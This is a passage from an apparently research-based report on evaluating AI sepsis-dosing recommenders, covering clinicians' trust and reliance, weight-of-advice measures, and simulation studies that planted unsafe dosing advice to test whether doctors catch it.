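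Low agreement isn't good evidence of insight either. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park and colleagues observed that sepsis policies score well on past records, while clinicians often find their recommendations spurious. The researchers suspected that the records contain too little variety in treatment and outcome. To test this, they trained models to predict how the severity of a patient's illness would change, with and without information about the treatment given. Adding the treatment information did not significantly improve the predictions.

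If a model cannot detect what treatments do, its ranking of them is mostly noise, and the policy will recommend whichever dose happened to precede good outcomes. The weak response to vasopressors in Ji and colleagues' roll-outs fits this explanation. But Park and colleagues' results are preliminary and have other possible explanations. The effect of a drug that acts within minutes may disappear in coarse time steps, or doctors may choose treatment so consistently from the patient's condition that recording the treatment adds little. The finding also may not apply to every decision. American hospitals, for example, varied widely in whether they added vasopressin.

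Like hazard analysis, expert review works even when nobody knows the best dose. Clinicians only need to recognise advice that is clearly wrong, such as giving 848 ml of fluid to a woman whose doctors are trying to remove fluid. Review is also cheap compared with a clinical trial. Streiffer and colleagues paid each reviewer $1,000 to review 80 visits, or $12.50 a visit. At that rate, three reviews of each of 150 cases would cost about $5,600, although intensive care cases might take longer to review.

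A review used in this way should reject a policy for unsafe advice, not for advice that is merely unfamiliar. The OVISS rule, for example, would have started vasopressin in far more patients than doctors did. If reviewers were asked whether they would do the same, they would often say no, and a panel that counted those answers as failures would reject the rule for the feature that a trial should test. If the panel is instead asked whether starting the drug would be dangerous, it can reject harmful recommendations and leave the question of benefit to a trial.

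## Measuring clinicians' trust and their reliance on advice

A policy that passes expert review can still occasionally give bad advice, so its safety also depends on how clinicians respond to each recommendation. Reviewers know that their job is to find faults and have no patient waiting, but a doctor on a night shift may see the same recommendation while a patient's blood pressure is falling. Researchers can study how clinicians respond before exposing any patient to the advice, by giving clinicians written cases and recording their decisions.

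Trust is a clinician's attitude towards the system, while reliance is what the clinician does with the advice. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Following bad advice is over-reliance, and ignoring good advice is under-reliance.

### Clinicians can doubt advice and still follow it

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust and reliance separately. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians online. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that a language model had drafted. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted it, how transparent it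 seemed and how likely they were to act on it.

Participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the correct ones, so they had some sense of which advice was poor. Yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). Overall they made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have achieved by rejecting every recommendation.

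The 50% figure is a poor guide to intensive care because the cases came from primary care, most participants were nurses, and a hospital would be unlikely to install a system that was wrong half the time. But the result shows why a trust score cannot replace a measure of behaviour, even when the score includes a question about the intention to act.

Automation bias, which the FDA warns about in its guidance, leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, such as giving a litre of fluid to a patient who is already fluid-overloaded because the software suggested it, from errors of omission, such as leaving a falling blood pressure untreated until the next suggestion arrives. An experiment that gives a recommendation for every case can detect only errors of commission.

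Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The label "AI" may not be the main cause of such errors. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from a machine or a person.

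Under-reliance is harder to notice because the patient receives ordinary care. If doctors ignore every suggestion, the system does no direct harm, but the hospital gains nothing from it and a trial would show no benefit.

### What to measure instead of trust

High trust is desirable only if the system's advice is sound, and a developer can raise trust without making the advice any safer. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed 11 clinicians mock-ups of an alert about intravenous fluid, and 8 preferred the version that did not mention AI. Omitting the mention of AI might increase acceptance, but it would also hide a fact that could prompt a doctor to check the advice.

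The acceptance rate has a similar weakness. Suppose two groups of doctors each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are unsafe.

| Group | Good advice followed | Unsafe advice followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| B | 70 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

Suppose two groups of clinicians each follow 80% of the advice, but group A rejects most of the unsafe recommendations and group B rejects none. An assessor should therefore report separately how often clinicians follow good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

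A study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used a stricter version that takes account of the clinician's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians who were wrong at first switched when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often clinicians kept to their own judgement when the advice was wrong. Neither measure counts cases in which the clinician already agreed with good advice, since the advice changed nothing.

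Both measures require a known correct answer for each case, which sepsis dosing lacks. Researchers can work around this by asking experts to rate every available treatment for a case, or by including advice so dangerous that competent clinicians would agree to reject it. They should also compare the final decisions with those of clinicians who received no advice, because clinicians can respond to the advice sensibly and still do no better than they would have alone.

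### Questionnaires, interviews and recorded decisions

Each method of studying trust or reliance leaves something out.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Attitudes and stated intentions | Whether the clinician would change a dose |
| Interview | Reasons, worries and experience of use | Influences the clinician has forgotten, did not notice or does not want to admit |
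| Think-aloud session | Reasoning during a decision | Unspoken influences, and how the clinician would reason without having to talk |
| Doses before and after advice | The size and direction of each change | The reason for the change, and whether it was right |
| Comparison of doctors with and without advice | The average effect on treatment | The effect on any one doctor |

Darla and colleagues combined a survey of 57 clinicians with the 11 interviews, all at one American academic health system. In the survey, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a general ward, 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care, the kind of patient a sepsis recommender is for. Such caution may be sensible. Because the survey asked about AI in general, the answers cannot predict how a doctor would respond to a particular recommended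 dose.

In the interviews, the researchers also discussed a case of septic shock with five participants: three physicians and two advanced practice providers (senior nurses or physician associates who make treatment decisions). These five were sceptical about AI advice on the first dose of fluid, for which a protocol already exists, and more open to advice on later fluid and the choice of vasopressor. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which trust was lower for sicker patients. Perhaps clinicians want help with hard decisions even though they trust the AI's advice less in those cases. But one different answer among five people changes a proportion by 20 percentage points, and Darla and colleagues present the scenario only as an illustration.

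### Weight of advice

When researchers record doses before and after the advice, they can calculate how far each clinician moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, the software advises 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.25. The weight of advice is (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.5, because the doctor moved halfway to the advised dose. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the first dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the advice. A negative weight means the doctor moved away from the advice.

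Studies of clinicians in other fields give some idea of typical weights. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, then saw a second estimate. They gave the second estimate an average weight of 0.44 when it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it came from another clinician. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave final estimates closer to the algorithm's than to their own initial ones. A high weight was desirable in these studies because evidence supported the algorithms, but it could be dangerous with an untested dosing policy.

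The measure breaks down when the first dose is close to the advised one, because the denominator is then nearly zero.

| Initial dose | Advised dose | Final dose | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −2 |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Undefined |

In the third and fourth rows, the doctor changed the dose by only 0.02 or 0.03, which may just be rounding. The weights are still far larger than in the first row, where the doctor changed the dose more. In the last row, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The doctor may have found the advice reassuring or ignored it, and it is impossible to tell which from the doses.

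Researchers deal with extreme values in different ways. The dermatology study cut all weights off at −1 and 1. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, excluded first answers that already equalled the advice and final answers outside the range between the first answer and the advice. The second exclusion would be a mistake in a safety study, because a doctor who moves away from the advised dose may have recognised that it was dangerous.

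A better approach is to set a minimum distance from the advice beforehand, such as 0.05 µg/kg/min, and report closer cases separately as changes in dose. Researchers can also divide the total movement towards the advice by the total distance from it. For the first and third rows of the table, the average weight is −0.75, which suggests that doctors move away from the advice. The ratio of the totals is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.10 + 0.01), or 0.27, which better reflects what the two doctors did.

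An average weight of 0.5 can also mean either that every doctor moved halfway towards the advice or that half of them adopted it and the rest ignored it. The difference matters if the advised dose is unsafe, because in the second case half of the patients would receive it in full.

Doctors who change a dose after seeing advice may do so only because they took a second look at the case. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed 105 of 228 prescriptions after seeing the AI's suggestion, but they might have changed some of these without it. Researchers can check by asking a comparison group to reconsider without any advice. Asking doctors to choose a dose before they see the advice may also affect their behaviour, since they may defend their first choice. A hospital that plans to show the advice first should test that arrangement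 too.

### How AI advice changed doses in an experiment with 86 doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared doctors who saw different information about the same patients, so it did not need a first dose from each doctor. After four practice cases, each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 12 patients from a set of 24. For some patients, the doctor saw only the clinical data. For others, the screen also showed the range of doses that past doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five readings that best matched the typical patient in the state the system had assigned.

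| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (*p* = 0.87) | 0.04 (*p* = 0.20) |
| AI doses | 90 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.010) |
| AI doses and explanation | 85 (*p* = 0.007) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.002) |

The AI doses had an effect large enough to matter clinically, since a shift of 90 ml an hour amounts to 360 ml over one of the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps. The explanation had no measurable additional effect.

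The researchers compared groups of doctors and counted a difference in either direction as a shift, so these shifts, unlike weights of advice, do not show how far any individual moved towards the suggestion. Two groups that received no advice would also differ somewhat by chance. The experiment does not prove that doctors prefer a machine's advice to their colleagues' advice, because the AI gave one number for each drug, whereas the information on other doctors was a chart of many doses, which is harder to follow.

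Attitudes were poor predictors of behaviour here as well. Doctors who were more enthusiastic about AI did not prescribe significantly closer to its suggestions, and those who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than the others. A developer relying on the ratings would therefore have learned little about how the explanations affected prescribing.

The experiment also found that doctors' prescriptions became more varied when the suggested dose was higher than they would otherwise have given, and more alike when it was lower. An average would not show this effect, which may arise because some doctors accept a large dose while others refuse it. In that case, a recommender could increase variation in care, which developers often hope to reduce.

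### Accepting part of the advice

Think-aloud sessions better show how clinicians respond when they neither fully accept nor fully reject advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from Boston and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to make treatment decisions for four real patients from those records. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what past doctors had most often done. The clinicians decided whether to increase, decrease or maintain the fluid and the vasopressor, and explained their thinking as they went. They made the first decision without AI and the other three with it.

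| Behaviour | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed it or overrode it, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The clinicians who negotiated accepted the system's advice on either fluid or the vasopressor, but not both, in 14 of the 36 decisions they made with it. One doctor agreed that a patient needed fluid and was happy to let the software set the amount. Another wanted to give the fluid first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. Some clinicians who ignored the advice became less confident in their decision but did not change it.

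The AI Clinician's retrospective score is less informative when doctors accept only part of its advice. The score estimates the policy's value assuming that patients receive both recommended doses at every step. A doctor who follows the fluid advice but refuses the vasopressor is using a different policy, which nobody has evaluated.

Participants made the same choice as the system in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. Their agreement with the usual choice of senior doctors fell from 63% without the advice to 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions made with the advice that departed from the senior doctors' usual choice, only 6 fully matched what the system recommended, so counting only full agreement would have missed most of these departures. The advice may therefore have unsettled some clinicians without persuading them, although the study was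 too small to establish this.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that researchers should stop treating reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting advice. They add that a wrong suggestion might still lead a clinician to order a useful test, which a score based only on the diagnosis or dose would miss. The 2023 sessions support this, since 11 of the 24 participants wanted to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to judge whether more fluid would help.

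A larger experiment tested whether partial acceptance leads to good decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each. Five experts had already rated every treatment option for each case without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the panel had rated it highest. The software found the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and favoured the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. It did not use reinforcement learning.

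| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring plan, which matched the recommendation on fluid or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. Neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A simple count would have recorded these neighbouring choices as rejections, although the recommendation may have helped the physicians reach them.

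The experiment also found signs of over-reliance. Physicians chose the exact recommended plan in 27% of decisions with advice and 8% without it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. No form of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (*p* = 0.077). The panel's ratings are only a substitute for patients' outcomes. Still, the results show that the quality of a system's advice and the quality of its users' decisions can differ widely, so an assessor has to measure both.

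### Do explanations help clinicians choose which advice to follow?

Explanations are meant to help doctors spot bad recommendations. For example, an explanation could reveal that the software gave great weight to a faulty reading. Clinicians say they want explanations. All 57 respondents to the survey by Darla and colleagues rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust.

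Clinicians can come to trust a system more without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In the 2023 think-aloud study, clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it listed the readings behind its assessment than when it showed the doses alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they agreed with its recommendations no more often. Some of the increase in the ratings may reflect familiarity, because every participant saw the doses alone before the explanations.

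Neither that study nor the experiment with 86 doctors had known correct answers, so they measured how much doctors followed the advice, not whether the advice they followed was right. Studies of diagnosis can test this directly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, describes a randomised experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the problem. The mere presence of an explanation can also reassure people. The Imperial researchers who ran the 86-doctor experiment cite earlier work outside medicine in which good and poor explanations increased the influence of advice by the same amount.

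These dosing studies provide stronger evidence against the simple explanations they tested than against explanations in general. In both studies, the explanations showed why the system had placed a patient in a particular group, but not why it preferred a certain dose for that group. A list of influential blood results gives a doctor little reason to choose a vasopressor over fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) also tried a chart that compared five possible treatments by their estimated value and by how often past doctors had used them. Several participants found this more useful for comparing alternatives. One dropped a plan to restart a vasopressor after seeing how few doctors had done so. This shows that such a chart can change a decision, but not that the new decision was better. Researchers can also use eye tracking in simulation to check whether doctors look at an explanation.

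Clinicians want evidence that a system improves outcomes, as well as an explanation of its reasoning. Participants in the think-aloud study wanted such evidence, and some suggested a randomised trial. The 86 doctors in the Imperial experiment rated randomised evidence as more important to their use of an AI system than observational evidence (3.33 against 3.01 on a five-point scale). Evidence about outcomes helps clinicians judge whether the advice deserves trust, which they cannot determine from an explanation of one recommendation.

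Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) reported similar findings in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. They interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at an American community hospital that had used TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis, for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked readings against fixed thresholds. They did not think that knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

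Their trust came from watching the alert over many patients, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its performance. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. Users also valued being able to question the developers about the design and to adjust the alert's sensitivity for their unit. They still worried that others would stop assessing patients for themselves. These views come from one hospital where staff had readily adopted the system. Separate research examined its effect on patients.

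Clinicians cannot learn from experience whether to trust a dosing recommender as easily as they can with TREWS. When TREWS raises an alert, a doctor can examine the patient and soon form a view on whether sepsis is likely. Its developers delayed alerts until there were signs of organ dysfunction, partly so that clinicians could check the alerts. After a change in vasopressor dose, the doctor sees the patient improve or deteriorate but never learns what another dose would have done. Doctors can therefore gain confidence in a policy after several patients recover, even if it contributed nothing to their recovery.

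Clinicians may not follow a recommender until a trial has shown that it works, but a trial may find no benefit if clinicians do not follow it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest starting with particular recommendations for particular kinds of patients, checking each one separately and introducing them in stages. Clinicians would then have evidence for each recommendation, instead of having to decide whether to trust the whole system.

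## Testing whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors working with language models, states that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether that oversight works. It adds that a second check improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first.

A policy trained on doctors' own decisions can learn to overlook the same problems they often overlook, and those doctors then have to notice the omission. Suppose a policy makes 20 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000. Ten are plainly absurd, and doctors catch 95% of them. The other ten reflect a bad habit common among doctors, who catch only 30% of them. About seven or eight unsafe recommendations get through, whereas the catch rate from a test that used only absurd errors would imply just one.

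Researchers can plant unsafe advice among safe advice in simulated cases and count how often doctors refuse it. This lets hospitals measure how well doctors catch unsafe advice without waiting for real mistakes.

### Planting unsafe advice in realistic cases

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports such a test from 2025, which several members of the AI Clinician team ran at Imperial College London. In a simulation suite, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. An experimenter played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. The sepsis had familiar causes, including pneumonia, a urinary infection and a perforated gut.

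The researchers, not a real system, wrote a safe and an unsafe recommendation for each patient. They varied which version each doctor saw, so that differences in the doctors' responses would not simply reflect some cases being harder. The unsafe versions were extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, vasopressor or both. For example, one patient had infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, and the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically.

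Doctors outside the experiment had checked the safe and unsafe labels beforehand and largely agreed with them. This check is essential when there is no established correct answer, but it also favours errors that doctors readily recognise. The test therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that most doctors would also make.

Each doctor received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust in the system. The researchers told the doctors that the software had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

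For each patient, the doctor first prescribed hourly doses of fluid and norepinephrine and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. The advice then appeared on a large screen with four explanations. The doctor rated their agreement with it and answered the earlier questions again.

The last question was whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This helps distinguish disagreement from concern about danger, since a doctor may prefer a smaller volume of fluid without expecting the larger one to cause harm. However, the question describes a more autonomous system than one that only displays advice, and some doctors who would have let a dose run might never have prescribed it themselves.

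### How often the doctors stopped it

The experiment produced 228 trials, one for each doctor and patient.

| Response after seeing the advice | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop automatic delivery | 83% (95% CI 75% to 91%) | 29% (21% to 37%) |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Not given |
| Average shift in fluid | 40 ml/hour | 80 ml/hour |
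| Average shift in vasopressor | 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.01 µg/kg/min |

The abstract reports that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The 92% includes cases in which the doctor would have let the unsafe dose run but asked for another opinion, while the 29% counts only refusals. Counting only refusals for both gives a fair comparison of 83% with 29%. If doctors asked for another opinion equally often whether or not they would stop the dose, about 55% of the safe recommendations would count as rejected under the definition used for the 92%.

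Those requests for help probably do not show that doctors had noticed the danger. The percentages imply that doctors would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let 13 run, and that they asked for another opinion in about 7 of those 13 (54%). The rate for all unsafe trials was 57%, so doctors who missed the danger were apparently no more likely to ask for help than those who saw it. Doctors had also wanted another opinion in 40% of trials before any advice appeared. At that rate, they would have asked in about 5 of the 13 cases anyway.

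Unsafe advice did make doctors more cautious overall, with requests for a senior colleague rising from 40% to 57% after they saw it (*p* = 0.016). But asking had no downside in the simulation, where they didn't have to wake anyone. The 92% figure is also right only if the senior colleague would always reject the dose. If senior doctors caught 83% of the errors passed on to them, the total would be about 90%, and perhaps less if an error that misled one doctor was likely to mislead another.

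### Junior doctors, senior doctors and the nurse

Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience (juniors) would have stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for seniors. The published *p*-value is 0.11, but a standard test on those two rates gives about 0.65, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Juniors wanted another opinion much more often, in 70% of trials compared with 28% for seniors. When these requests are counted, juniors would have stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

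These rates imply that clinicians neither refused nor asked for help with six unsafe recommendations, about two shown to juniors and four to seniors. Six cases are too few to show that seniors are the greater risk, but they do suggest that a hospital should not exempt doctors from a second check merely because they are experienced.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then challenged the decision on whether to stop the dose, making up to three scripted attempts to change it. The decision stayed the same in 36 of the 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors who had meant to stop an unsafe dose agreed to let it run.

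Two out of 38 is about 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The risk may be higher for junior doctors, since both of the doctors who changed their minds were junior. The researchers think a short briefing on the software's benefits, limits and legal position, the points the nurse raised, might have prevented the changes. The experimenter was also a stranger reading from a script, and a doctor might give more weight to an experienced nurse they knew, whether that nurse defended the advice or questioned it.

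### Influence on doctors who refused the advice

Doctors can reject an unsafe dose and still move their own dose towards it. After unsafe advice, they shifted their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min. This was more than the usual variation between doctors, whose first doses differed from the group average by 0.04 µg/kg/min on average in the half of participants with eye-tracking data.

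The unsafe doses were further from doctors' initial choices, so doctors had more room to move towards them. The weight of advice, which adjusts for that distance, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. This is less reassuring than the refusal rates because it does not clearly show that doctors gave unsafe doses less weight when choosing their final dose. In one case that the researchers examined closely, unsafe advice clearly changed the vasopressor doses of the group as a whole, but not those of the doctors who had not asked for help. A safety test should therefore report final doses as well as refusals, and check how many of the final doses are unsafe.

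### Did the explanations help?

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a 2024 companion paper to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, examines where the doctors looked. The doctors wore glasses that recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The equipment gave usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors, and only 6 of those 19 were senior.

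The four explanations showed how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most influential readings, and the three past cases that most influenced the system. If explanations help doctors catch errors, one might expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice looks wrong.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe (*p* = 0.002). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. Doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice.

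The doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI material as when looking at the clinical information. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have read the AI material less attentively. Yet they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

These results leave open whether explanations can help doctors catch unsafe advice. The doctors had just examined the patient, and someone who already knows that the blood pressure is high doesn't need an explanation to reject a huge increase in vasopressor. They might have consulted the explanations if the error had been subtler. The researchers also used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the text couldn't have helped doctors tell them apart. A better test would compare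 accurate, poor and absent explanations for both safe and unsafe advice.

In this experiment, the doctors appear to have relied on their own assessment of the patient. A developer should not claim in the safety case that explanations help doctors catch errors without evidence that they do.

### How much unsafe advice would get through?

Festor and colleagues estimated that the retrained AI Clinician gives unsafe advice 1.9% of the time. If that rate and the simulation's refusal rates held in practice, 1,000 recommendations would divide as follows.

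| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors stop it | 16 | 284 | 300 |
| Doctors let it through | 3 | 697 | 700 |
| Total | 19 | 981 | 1,000 |

The check would cut the share of unsafe recommendations from 1.9% to just under 0.5%. In a unit with 20 eligible patients, each getting a recommendation every four hours, 1,000 recommendations would take about eight days, so nearly three unsafe ones a week would still get through. The confidence interval for the refusal rate gives a range of about two to five in every 1,000.

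Doctors would stop 18 safe recommendations for every unsafe one, so only about 5% of their refusals would concern unsafe advice. A hospital could not tell from the number of refusals whether the policy was safe or dangerous. The refusals would also take time and block nearly a third of the safe advice, some of which might have helped patients.

The calculation combines two definitions of "unsafe". The 1.9% includes every decision that matched one of the four hazard scenarios, some of which may have been reasonable and others easy to miss. The 83% comes from doses that the researchers deliberately made extreme. Doctors would probably catch a smaller share of the 19 than the table shows, although fewer than 19 might be harmful. The table shows how the rates interact, but it is not reliable enough for a hospital to use as a forecast.

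### Why the simulation may overstate the catch rate

A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, compared with about one recommendation in 50 in the calculation. At the lower rate, a doctor who saw six recommendations would have an 11% chance of seeing any unsafe advice. People who rarely find errors may stop looking for them. The doctors in the experiment also had to say, for every patient, whether they would stop the dose. This question would itself have made them more alert, and a bedside display may not include it.

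The doctors also faced no time pressure. They could take as long as they liked, averaged 5.4 minutes per patient, and had no other patients to look after. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, lists time pressure among the conditions that can make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. It also reports a warning from an interview-based study in intensive care that clinicians may become less able to detect errors as a system takes over more of the work. A one-hour session cannot show whether error detection declines over months of use.

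All the participants came to one simulation centre, many of them from the local hospital group, and 21% had some experience of AI research. Each doctor made only one decision per patient. At a real bedside, a doctor who let a bad dose through could see the blood pressure respond and correct the dose within the hour. The simulation may therefore underestimate how often staff catch an error before it does lasting harm, though this applies less to excess fluid than to norepinephrine, whose effects wear off quickly.

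Nurses normally adjust the infusion, so they might be best placed to catch a bad vasopressor dose, but the experiment did not test them.

Planted errors in other kinds of medical work have proved harder to catch. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Some of these errors were omissions, which are harder to see than a dose that is far too high. A sepsis test should include omissions too, such as advice that looks moderate but leaves out a vasopressor the patient needs.

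Researchers can study a system's natural errors instead of planting their own, but they then need another way to find the ones that users miss. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, found that cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a model's responses and identified such errors most of the time. But cardiologists cannot report errors they overlook. Planting errors avoids this problem because researchers know in advance where every error is.

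### When the unusual advice is better

The Imperial researchers describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma" in which a learned policy's advice may be better on average but occasionally harmful, and doctors are not told whether a given recommendation is useful or dangerous. Doctors have to reject the dangerous departures from usual practice without also rejecting the useful ones.

The simulation could not test whether doctors can tell unsafe advice from advice that is unfamiliar but beneficial. The researchers designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, so a doctor who rejected everything unfamiliar would have scored well. If doctors stopped unfamiliar but beneficial advice as often as they stopped the unsafe doses, only 17 of every 100 such recommendations would reach a patient, yet the refusal rate for unsafe doses would still look excellent.

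Doctors refused 29% of the safe recommendations, but many of these refusals may have been matters of preference. Doctors who saw identical information differed from the group average by about 217 ml of fluid an hour in their first prescriptions, so almost any fluid dose will look wrong to some of them.

The test would be more informative with a third group of cases, in which the advice surprises most doctors but is supported by good evidence. Sepsis dosing offers few such cases, because the policy would be less necessary if that evidence existed. Researchers could take cases from another treatment for which a randomised trial had overturned common practice, and test doctors who had not yet adopted the change. The results would show whether doctors can tell good surprising advice from bad, or simply reject any advice that surprises them.

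For similar experiments, the researchers recommend defining unsafe advice using a panel of experts, legal documents that show which decisions could make a doctor liable, or both. A definition based on liability could label more of the useful departures from usual care unsafe, because doctors may feel most exposed to liability when they depart from usual care.

### Supervision, training and warnings

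The simulation supports giving junior doctors ready access to a senior colleague, and the researchers suggest that some tools might be suitable for juniors only on that condition. At the simulation's rates, 1,000 recommendations would lead to about 364 requests for another opinion, only 11 of them about unsafe advice. Many of those requests would arise without any software, but a hospital should still check that enough seniors are available to answer them, including at night.

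General AI training gives clinicians limited protection against faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received error-free advice.

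More specific practice may work better. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians train on deliberately wrong AI advice, assess the patient before looking at the software, and pause when its advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. The Imperial doctors assessed the patient and chose a dose before they saw the advice, so clinicians who see the advice first may not match their 83% refusal rate.

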